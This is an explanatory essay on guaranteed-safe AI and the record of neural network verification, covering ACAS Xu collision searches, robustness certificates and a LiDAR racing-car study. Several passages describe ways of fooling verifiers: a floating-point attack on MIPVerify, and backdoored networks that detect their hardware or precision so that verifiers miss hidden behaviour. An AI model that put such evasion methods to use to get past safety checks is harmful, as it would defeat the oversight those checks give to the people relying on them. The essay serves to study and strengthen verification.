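# World-model error in guaranteed-safe AI: what neural network verification practice shows

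## What a proof relative to a model says

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical safety guarantee. Its proponents want to model the world in which a system will act, specify which effects on that world are acceptable, and prove that the system will have only those effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

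No general-purpose AI system has such a guarantee today. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current methods cannot support strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable systems. Researchers in neural network verification have been proving statements of this sort about much smaller systems for years. Clark Barrett, one of the seventeen, also helped to build Reluplex, an influential early solver in that field. The field therefore has a record of how useful such proofs have been, which arguments about future AI usually lack. Interpreting that record requires knowing exactly what a verifier proves.

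### A query about a network

A trained neural network is a fixed function from input numbers to output numbers. Neural network verification means proving that the outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes the task using a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, here called Y. The verifier has to show that f(x) falls outside Y for every x in X. Testing individual inputs can't show this, because X usually contains infinitely many points.

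Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their solver with a network that a reader can check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Both neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs: a ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is the sum of their results. For x = 0.5 the neurons give 0.5 and 0, so the output is 0.5. For x = −0.5 they give 0 and 0.5, and the output is again 0.5. In other words, the network computes the absolute value of x. (Katz and colleagues describe it as returning its input unchanged, which is true for the inputs from 0 to 1 that they go on to ask about.)

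Now let X be all inputs from −1 to 1, and let Y be all outputs of 1.5 or more. Bound propagation, which takes little compute, pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Each neuron's result lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. That range overlaps with Y, so it can't rule out an output in Y. The bound is loose because it ignores the fact that the two neurons can never both be at 1. The solver therefore splits the inputs into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the neuron that receives −x gives 0, and the output lies between 0 and 1. If x is 0 or less, the neuron that receives x gives 0, and the output again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input in X and neither reaches 1.5, which proves that no input in X gives an output in Y.

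Real solvers do much the same on a larger scale, using a method called branch and bound. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as repeatedly splitting on neurons whose state the bounds don't determine, until every subproblem has an answer. Katz and colleagues point out that a naive solver facing n ReLUs can end up with 2ⁿ subproblems, so solver designers put much of their effort into avoiding most of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the field's annual contest combine branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. A solver is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a real counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output lies in Y. For instance, if Y had been the outputs from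 0.5 to 1, x = 0.5 would have been a counterexample.

The proof above covers only inputs in X, so it does not cover x = 2, where the network outputs 2. Choosing X therefore means assuming that inputs outside it will not occur in the world or do not matter.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows how large that claim can be. It includes a small network for recognising when a chatbot user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Ladner and colleagues describe how the designers took each sentence of this kind, generated variants with the same meaning, converted the variants into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around them. A solver can then prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But if a user asks the question in words the designers never generated, the resulting point may fall outside the box, in which case the proof is still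 correct but does not apply to that user.

### Adding a model of the world

A network that steers a system is harder to verify because its outputs change the system, which then affects its next inputs. An output that looks harmless can therefore lead to a crash twenty steps later. Closed-loop verification means proving a property of the network together with a model of the system over many time steps.

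*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) defines one verification problem for the network alone and another for the closed loop. For the network alone, the claim to prove is that if the measurements y satisfy one condition, then the control outputs u = h(y) satisfy another. For the closed loop, the claim is that if the system starts in one of the stated initial states, then its state x(t) satisfies the safety property at every later time t. Stating the closed-loop claim also requires equations for how the state changes under the network's outputs (the dynamics) and a function that gives the measurements the network will receive in each state (the observation model).

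Suppose the two-neuron network controls a cart on a rail, and the cart must stay within one metre of a mark. At each step a sensor reports s, the cart's position in metres to the right of the mark. The network outputs |s|, and a motor moves the cart left by half that distance. If the cart starts between 0 and 1, its position after one step is s/2, which is also between 0 and 1, and the same argument applies to every later step. This is a full closed-loop proof, valid for unlimited time, that the cart stays within one metre of the mark.

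Now suppose the real sensor reads ten centimetres low. A cart standing exactly on the mark produces a reading of −0.1, the network outputs 0.1, and the motor moves the cart five centimetres to the left. The next reading is −0.15, so the next move is larger. By the sixth step the cart is more than a metre from the mark and still accelerating. Everything the verifier proved about the network still holds. The arithmetic of the loop is also correct, but only for the system the equations describe, which does not include the sensor's error.

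The obvious remedy is to put the sensor error into the model. An over-approximation is a model that allows every real behaviour and some that never occur, so a proof about it also holds for the real system. If the observation model had allowed any reading within ten centimetres of the truth, a complete search would have found the runaway cart before anyone built it. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe the same technique for the dynamics. A network verifier finds every action the network could take within a small cell of states, and the over-approximated dynamics are then applied to that whole set of actions. Over-approximation works well against errors no larger than the modeller allowed for.

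The mathematics cannot provide evidence that the equations match the cart. Ivanov and colleagues face this problem when they consider replacing the plant (the physical system under control) with a neural network that imitates it, so that existing solvers can handle the whole control loop. They object that it is unclear how properties of the imitation relate to properties of the actual plant.

The shortcut has since become part of a benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a task in which the solver certifies the stability of a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The task represents the drone's dynamics with a small network, which the designers trained to approximate a two-dimensional quadrotor so that the problem would contain only ReLUs. This is a reasonable way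 to test solvers, but the certificate is evidence about a real drone only to the extent that the network approximates the drone's dynamics accurately.

Sensors can be harder to model than motors. The cart's position sensor has a one-line observation model, but a camera needs a function from the state of the world to every pixel. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) lists realistic perception, such as camera and lidar data, among the open issues for closed-loop work.

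### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI keeps this scheme and enlarges every part of it. Dalrymple and colleagues build it from three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces an auditable guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

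Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI insist on a world model because without one a specification can only restrict how outputs relate to inputs, and people mostly care about outcomes. For example, a specification can forbid recommending more than ten milligrams of a drug without a world model, but it needs a model of patients to forbid poisoning them.

Their definition sets three requirements. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it need not prove perfect safety. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation qualifies, and so does an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. The world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should conservatively over-approximate them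 if feasible.

Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that last requirement. For the cart, somebody has to think of the sensor. For a general AI system, covering "all potential future effects" is an enormous demand, even when limited to the relevant ones. "If feasible" is also a large concession, because over-approximation is what justifies applying a proof about the model to the real system. Where it is infeasible, that step needs another justification.

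Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect the world model to be complete or certain. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. They want the model to use probabilities where there is a basis for them, and otherwise to represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be given a single probability but can be expressed as a set of possibilities. Their main example is human behaviour. The model can include a range of things a person might do without predicting which one they will do, and the verifier must then establish safety for each of them.

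They rank the ways of obtaining a world model on six levels, by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the cart.

| Level | World model | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | A controller trained on past runs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that imitates recorded carts |
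| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, open to the test of whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote | A learned distribution over equations of motion, which should favour the engineers' own |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations with a spread of sensor offsets and motor strengths, checked line by line |
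| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law | Equations derived from mechanics and electronics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that holds whatever the sensor and motor do |

Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers who write a model by hand can reach level 4 or 5, and say engineers have written adequate models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They doubt that hand-written models will be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or an ecosystem, and expect machine learning to produce those models. A language model that writes probabilistic programs might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its own hardware and weaker models of its social surroundings. A safety argument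 that relies on both is no stronger than the weaker model.

Even the highest levels of the scale have problems. At level 5, the proof fails because the cart's sensor might report any value, and a reading of 10 makes the cart jump five metres. Level 4 has a subtler gap, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine. Similarly, the laws of mechanics do not determine whether a technician calibrated the cart's sensor.

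The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is supporting work on the modelling languages through its Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out in 2024 to show frontier AI delivering economic value in safety-critical domains with mathematical guarantees. Some of the funded teams are designing formal languages to represent different sources of uncertainty, so that later teams can soundly over-approximate a wide range of application domains.

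### What the guarantee depends on

A guarantee of this kind is conditional. The system is safe if the world model covers reality, the specification captures harm, and the object the verifier checked is the one in use.

Let R be the courses of events that the deployed system could actually bring about, M those that the world model allows, S those that the specification accepts, and H the harmful ones. The verifier proves that M lies inside S. To conclude that R contains nothing harmful, we also need to know that R lies inside M and that S contains nothing from H. No verifier can establish either of these, because nobody has defined R or H mathematically. Over-approximation makes M larger, so R is more likely to fit inside M, but it is harder to prove that M fits inside S.

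If one of these conditions fails, the system may still be safe, but the certificate is no longer a reason to believe so. The failure does not change how the certificate looks.

**Model error** is any difference between what the world model allows or predicts and what happens. It is dangerous when the model leaves out something real, as with the badly calibrated sensor. Allowing things that never happen only makes the proven bounds looser. The two best-documented cases in the verification of small systems, a racing car and a taxiing aircraft, concern how the model represents sensors.

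**Specification error** is a mismatch between the specification and what people would count as harm. It can be harmless, as when a specification forbids acceptable behaviour. Katz and colleagues tested whether networks for avoiding aircraft collisions could ever rate "clear of conflict" as the worst possible advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Thirty-five networks could, and this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable.

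The opposite case, a specification that accepts something harmful, is more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy for harm may track actual harm in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimises against the proxy. Specification error is also hard to separate from model error, since a specification can only forbid what the model has variables for. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a robust formal version of "never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model.

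**Solver or implementation error** covers bugs in the verifier and differences between the network's mathematical definition and how it runs on a computer. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, according to Ladner and colleagues. The winner had one such answer against 3,164 solved instances, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955. These counts may miss some errors, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the answer of whichever tool produces a valid counterexample, so a faulty proof goes undetected if no other tool refutes it.

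Rounding creates a gap between the mathematical model of a network and the network that runs on a computer. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations matters. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their safeguards against rounding did not guarantee that everything the solver reported as proved was true (soundness). In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to attack verified networks.

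Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves something about the ideal network, while the deployed network is a different mathematical object whose results can vary with the hardware. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The attack requires someone to plant a backdoor, but it still shows that treating the checked network as the deployed one is a substantive assumption.

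But solver and implementation errors are easier to check for than the others, because everything in dispute is inside a computer. Researchers can test solvers on problems with known answers, and the competition already includes a hundred logic puzzles encoded as networks for this purpose. They can make solvers output proofs for a separate program to check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal. They could even prove properties of the network as computed in the deployed arithmetic, although Szász and colleagues expect that to take far more computation. No comparable procedure exists for checking a world model against the world, or a specification against everything people would object to.

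That may be why, in verifying small systems, errors in the model and the specification have often mattered more than errors in the solver. The same may not hold for general AI, which might be so hard to verify that the solver becomes the bottleneck again. Proponents also have replies to model error, including error bounds, conservative models, monitoring during operation and narrower targets. The cart's model needed one more line, but it is much less clear what would need to be added to the model of a system whose surroundings include people.

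## What exact solvers settle and what they leave open

ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft, is one of the most popular test cases in neural network verification. Once a second it takes the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the "intruder") and issues one of five advisories. These are a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn.

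The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes, raising concern that it would not fit on certified aircraft computers. Katz and colleagues studied a replacement of less than three megabytes, made up of 45 small neural networks. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

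### Properties of a single step

Engineers had tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a fault between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, each concerning only a single run of a network. Reluplex proved most of them. It also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations and gave the developers a reason to retrain that network. Checking the first property took about 110 hours, and Reluplex still ran out of time on four of the 45 networks.

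Solvers have since improved. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 queries based on the same ten properties, and three tools answered all of them.

Even when a solver answers every query, we learn little about collisions. Katz and colleagues proved the third property, for example, for all 42 networks they tested. It requires that the network's advice not be "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with the drone moving at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time even a strong turn moves the drone sideways by less than 30 feet.

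Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count any approach within 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision. By that standard, if the aircraft are level with each other, every encounter the third property covers ends in a near-collision whatever the network advises. The fifth property requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left at the same altitude, but it applies only at distances between 250 and 400 feet, where the near-collision has already happened.

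Katz and colleagues wanted to check that the networks gave consistent and sensible advice. They left to later work the question of whether following that advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran point out that this is a closed-loop question, and that the advisory may change a second later. Any of the four turns would satisfy the third property, even if the next advisory reversed it.

### Searching backwards from a collision

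Bak and Tran studied the closed-loop question under assumptions that favoured the system. Sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once, and both aircraft keep a constant speed, with the intruder flying in a straight line. A real system would face much harder conditions, but they argue that it should at least be safe under ideal ones. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, the limit of the system's range. The drone may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

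Their method avoids reasoning about ReLUs altogether. First, they round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of a network. This is the quantised system, and it has only finitely many possible inputs, so one can find out what a network does on each of them simply by running it. (In effect, this turns the networks back into a large lookup table.)

Second, they search backwards from all possible collisions, which they divide into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, the equations of motion give exactly the states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. The program runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and discards any for which the networks would have given a different advisory. It then repeats this for the second before that. If it runs out of earlier states, nothing leads to that collision. If it reaches a state outside the system's range,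 it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

It usually found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow drone began turning as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the advisories turned it back into it.

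Since many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, they then tried narrower ranges of speed:

| What the query covers | Result |
|---|---|
| One step, with the intruder close ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict", on 42 networks |
| Whole encounters, drone at 200 ft/s and intruder at 185 ft/s | No collisions in the quantised system |
| Whole encounters, drone at 1,000–1,200 ft/s | No collisions in the quantised system |
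| Whole encounters, drone at 950–1,000 ft/s | A collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s |
| Whole encounters, drone at 100–1,200 ft/s | Collisions in the original system, usually within a minute |

Every row concerns the same family of networks, and solver error does not explain the different results. Whether the networks passed depended on which property the researchers chose and how wide a range of situations they checked. The proof for fast drones took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, which is impressive as a computation, but it covers only speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour), around the speed of sound. The proof also applies only to the quantised system, so engineers relying on it would have to build the rounding into the drone.

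The collisions are more informative than the proofs because Bak and Tran used an idealised model. It leaves out intruders that turn and sensors that err, so a proof about it may fail in the real world. But a real intruder can fly straight and a real sensor can be accurate, so a collision in the model is strong evidence of a real fault. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the model assumes that aircraft can start a turn instantly, which none can. With an over-approximation, by contrast, proofs carry over to the real system but counterexamples may be false alarms.

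Exact analysis was also much better than simulation at finding these particular faults. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and found about 17 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters. In another 100 batches, the aircraft only reached the same altitude later on, and they found 0.07 collisions per batch, or about seven in 150 million encounters. The drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those seven, whereas the backward search had found a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

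One of the collisions suggests why random sampling misses so much. In an encounter lasting 159 seconds, the advisory switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end. At that moment the intruder was passing directly behind the drone, where the angle that describes its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so a small change in direction greatly changed the number the network received. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. A random simulation would find it only if the starting state happened to bring the intruder across the jump at a critical moment.

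These rates do not predict accidents, because Bak and Tran drew the starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range, and real traffic is distributed very differently. The system's designers had used statistical models of real encounters, with sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, and compared the number of near-collisions with and without the system. That is a sensible measure of overall benefit, but a system can do well on it and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as when the drone turned back into the intruder's path.

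### Which images a certificate covers

Scope matters just as much for image classifiers. The standard query starts from one test picture and allows every pixel to change by at most a small fixed amount. If a solver proves that no such change alters the network's classification, the network has a robustness certificate for that picture. The permitted changes are called the **perturbation set**. Like any input set, it rests on an assumption, in this case about how pictures vary in practice.

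The perturbation sets that solvers can handle are small. Several benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe let each pixel change by only 1, 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If a camera movement shifts the image of a black post against a white wall by one pixel, some pixels change from black to white, a difference of 255 steps, and the new picture lies far outside the set. Rotating the camera, adding rain or fog, or putting a new object in front of the wall has the same effect.

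Some benchmark designers have tried to build perturbation sets from more realistic changes. One benchmark covers only tiny camera movements in a room, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. Another attaches a generative model to a classifier of handwritten digits to produce slanted versions of each digit. Six tools answered all 72 of its queries. This improves on changing pixels independently, but the results cover only the slanted digits that the generative model produces. The proof depends on a learned model of the world, and someone has to check that model against real handwriting.

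Other changes are hard to express as a set of inputs around a picture. The competition includes a network that recognises 96 percent of German road signs in testing but only 82 percent of Chinese ones, even though the comparison leaves out Chinese signs with no German equivalent. Checking the network against small pixel changes to German signs would not have revealed this gap.

A certificate also applies to a single picture, and a camera in use will almost never take exactly the same one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and has a certificate for. One of the competition's networks classifies 84 percent of its test pictures correctly and has certificates for 66 percent, for changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel. It is reasonable to expect a similar rate on new pictures that resemble the test pictures,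 but this is a statistical judgement that no solver can prove.

### When the solver is wrong

In the cases discussed so far, the solvers answered correctly, and the limits came from the question they were given. But solvers also make mistakes. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier that mishandles rounding offers no safety guarantee against an attacker.

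They demonstrated this on a complete solver called MIPVerify, in three steps:

1. Take a picture that has a certificate and darken it until the certificate only just holds, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose it.
2. Use the solver to find the permitted alteration that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Nudge the pixels of that altered picture at random, by less than a millionth of the brightness scale, until rounding errors in the software that runs the network tip the answer over.

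The result is a picture that the solver had ruled out. Jia and Rinard tried 64 pictures on each of five ways of running the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded most often with a fast method that has larger rounding errors, where half of the attempts worked.

Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin to fix this. An example would be verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. They point out that nobody has shown that the solver's errors stay within the margin, and that an attacker who designs the network can make them larger.

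Other attacks begin with the network. Szász and colleagues describe one by Zombori and colleagues (2021), who built a network that causes numerical errors in the optimisation software some verifiers rely on, so that the verifiers fail to detect a hidden behaviour. Szász and colleagues tried the attack on eight verifier set-ups, and it worked on three.

Their own backdoors work even if the verifier makes no arithmetic errors. One of their networks classified 98 percent of handwritten digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time, but almost none when it handled one at a time. The difference arose because the processor added the same numbers in a different order. All the verifiers detected that backdoor, but all missed a similar one that activates only when the deployed network runs at a different numerical precision from the verifier.

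Solvers also have ordinary bugs. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard to find, and the fourth-placed tool gave eight faulty answers on it. Answers that nobody can check are more troubling. On a benchmark of small vision transformers (a type of image network), the tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the overall winner reported 123. The tenth-placed tool may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It received full marks because no competitor produced a counterexample. The designers of this benchmark had already removed queries with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers.

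Solver accuracy matters, especially where someone might benefit from a false certificate. The attacks require an adversary who either chooses an image right at the edge of what the solver can certify or plants something in the network. But the ACAS Xu collisions happened without an adversary, with ordinary networks under ideal conditions, and checking the third property without error would not have prevented any of them.

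### What better solvers can repair

The known solver problems all have plausible repairs, although some require substantial resources. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking that no counterexample exists is harder, but a solver can record how it split the problem into cases and derived the bounds in each one. A small separate program can then confirm that the cases cover every permitted input and that the bounds follow. In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested producing proofs of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues report a growing body of research on them.

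Suitable network design can eliminate rounding errors. If every exact result is a whole number and the computer's error is always less than a half, rounding to the nearest whole number recovers the exact result. Jia and Rinard propose applying this idea to networks by restricting neurons' values to multiples of s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁. Every weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁, and rounding to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than half of s₀s₁. However, these networks are more restricted, and researchers know less about how to train them to be robust.

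Because computers differ, we need to state more precisely what the verifier is checking. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is reliable for a deployed network if the computer always performs the operations in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This means giving up some of the flexibility that makes graphics processors fast.

In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 they required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still come out differently on other software.

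Building a good solver has also become easier. A small team that includes Bak built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition and gave no faulty answers in the main part.

Network size still limits exact solvers. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winning tool failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 queries about image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. For larger networks, the solver's limits may well prevent a proof from being completed. But users can see when a proof is unfinished, and faster algorithms or more computing power may finish it.

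### Why proof cannot repair the model

A better solver would not reduce model error. Even if a solver with unlimited speed and perfect accuracy analysed Bak and Tran's model, the results would still depend on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. Researchers could instead assume that the intruder turns by at most 3 degrees per second. Any proof they then obtained would cover many more encounters, but it would still depend on no intruder turning faster than that.

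They could not drop the limit either. As Bak and Tran note, no advisory system can be safe against an intruder that is faster than the drone and manoeuvres to hit it, so a model that allowed every possible intruder would make the safety property false. Someone has to choose a limit that is loose enough to cover real traffic and tight enough for a proof to succeed. Checking whether the limit covers real traffic requires flight records, because the answer depends on how pilots fly.

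The repairs to solvers work because they compare one mathematical object with another. The ideal network and the network in 32-bit arithmetic both have exact definitions, so a proof can bound how far apart their outputs are. The intruder has no exact definition, so any proof about its behaviour must start from a description of it, and proving that description correct would require another description.

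Hardware blurs this distinction slightly, because a proof about 32-bit arithmetic assumes that a physical chip, which can fail, carries out the arithmetic as specified. But manufacturers design and test chips to match a specification, whereas nobody can make the other air traffic match the verifier's model. Weather may also differ from what a camera model assumes, so the assumption of perfect sensors is much harder to replace when a network steers using camera images.

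## Errors in the model of the sensors: a racing car and a taxiing aircraft

In robotics, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in a model and how it performs in reality. Measuring this gap for a verified controller requires running the controller on real hardware and counting the failures. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did this in *Case Study* with a one-tenth-scale self-driving racing car. A neural network steers the car along hallways using LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits.

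### A proof about a hallway

The model of the car has four variables: its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. If the front wheels are turned by an angle δ, the position and heading change at the rates

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45,

where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. The throttle is constant, so the speed levels off at about 2.4 metres per second. Ten times a second, the network chooses a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way.

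The LiDAR model uses simple geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to that wall, the sensor should read d / cos φ. For a car 0.75 metres from a wall, the reading is 1.5 metres at 60 degrees, 4.3 metres at 80 degrees and 4.8 metres at 81 degrees. For rays nearly parallel to the wall, a tiny uncertainty about the car's heading therefore causes a large uncertainty about the reading. Near a corner, it may also be uncertain which wall a ray will hit, and the verifier then has to check each possibility separately.

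Ivanov and colleagues used the verifier Verisig to check whether a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway would never come within 0.3 metres of a wall for 7 seconds, long enough to turn the first corner and get about halfway down the next hallway. Verisig had to cut the strip into slices at most half a centimetre wide and often needed more than an hour for each slice. The network took up only about 10 percent of the verification time. The rest went on the car and especially the LiDAR model, even though the modelled hallway contains only straight walls. A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but the largest set-up that Verisig could more or less handle had 41.

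Most of the controllers, including all twelve discussed here, used 21 rays. The team trained six of the twelve with DDPG and six with TD3, both reinforcement learning methods. Verisig proved the property for seven, ran out of time on four and crashed while checking one. It did not refute the property for any of them, so whether the five unverified controllers were safe in the model remained unknown.

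### Ten runs per controller

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one but contained reflective surfaces. A ray that hits one of these can bounce away, and the sensor then registers open space where there is a wall. The team ran each controller ten times for 7 seconds with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a more lenient criterion than the 0.3-metre distance from the wall used in the proof.

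| Controllers | Property proved? | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, smaller network, no. 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, smaller network, no. 2 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, smaller network, no. 3 | No, out of time | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, larger network, three controllers | No, out of time | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, five controllers | Yes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 (9 of 10 each) |
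| TD3, one controller | No, verifier crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All twelve | | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

The proofs rule out hitting a wall in the first 7 seconds for all seven verified controllers, but each of them did so. Although the sample is small, even one such crash shows that something happened in the real hallway that the model did not allow.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the covered runs that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects, which seems right. They also say that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance in those runs. If they mean that verified controllers did better than unverified ones, their table does not support the claim. With the surfaces covered, verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 percent) and unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90 percent). With the surfaces uncovered, verified controllers were safe in 47 of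 70 runs (67 percent) and unverified ones in 29 of 50 (58 percent). Training method predicted safety much better than verification did in the uncovered hallway, where TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60.

The runs also don't show that verification is useless or harmful. The contrast between the first and third controllers is unlikely to be luck. If both had the same true success rate, a gap as wide as 0 against 8 would come up less than once in a thousand comparisons. But it compares only individual networks, and the third controller might well have been provable with more computing time. Nine safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 percent to more than 99 percent. All the runs also used one car with one sensor in one building, so we can't infer from them how often a proof of this kind would fail elsewhere.

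The effort needed to verify a controller gave an imperfect warning of failure. Verisig needed slices of 0.2 centimetres for the two DDPG controllers it verified, compared with 0.5 centimetres for the five TD3 controllers, and those two DDPG controllers were the ones that failed. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs finer slices is more sensitive to its inputs. However, the third DDPG controller could not be verified even with slices of 0.1 centimetres, yet it completed 8 runs safely. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, use a related signal. They measure how large a region of operating conditions a controller can handle in statistical tests, and find that the size of this region indicates the controller's quality before deployment.

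### Adding the sensor's faults to the model

The model did not account for missing rays, a fault that was easy to describe once the car had crashed. When the team deleted five random rays near the corner in simulation, the first DDPG controller was safe in 24 percent of runs, and two of the verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 percent. But adding this fault to the model would have made the safety property false for all three controllers, so no verifier could have proved it. The team also tried and failed to train a controller that could cope with missing rays.

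Missing rays may not be the only problem. *ModelGuard* (2021) compared 88 LiDAR traces from the real runs with a neural network model of the sensor. For each trace, a program searched for any position and heading in the hallway at which the model would give similar readings. It tolerated errors of about a tenth of the measuring scale and ignored the four worst of the 21 rays. It found a match for 55 traces. The other 33 probably do not fit the model, though the search covered only part of the possible positions and reached an average confidence of 0.6.

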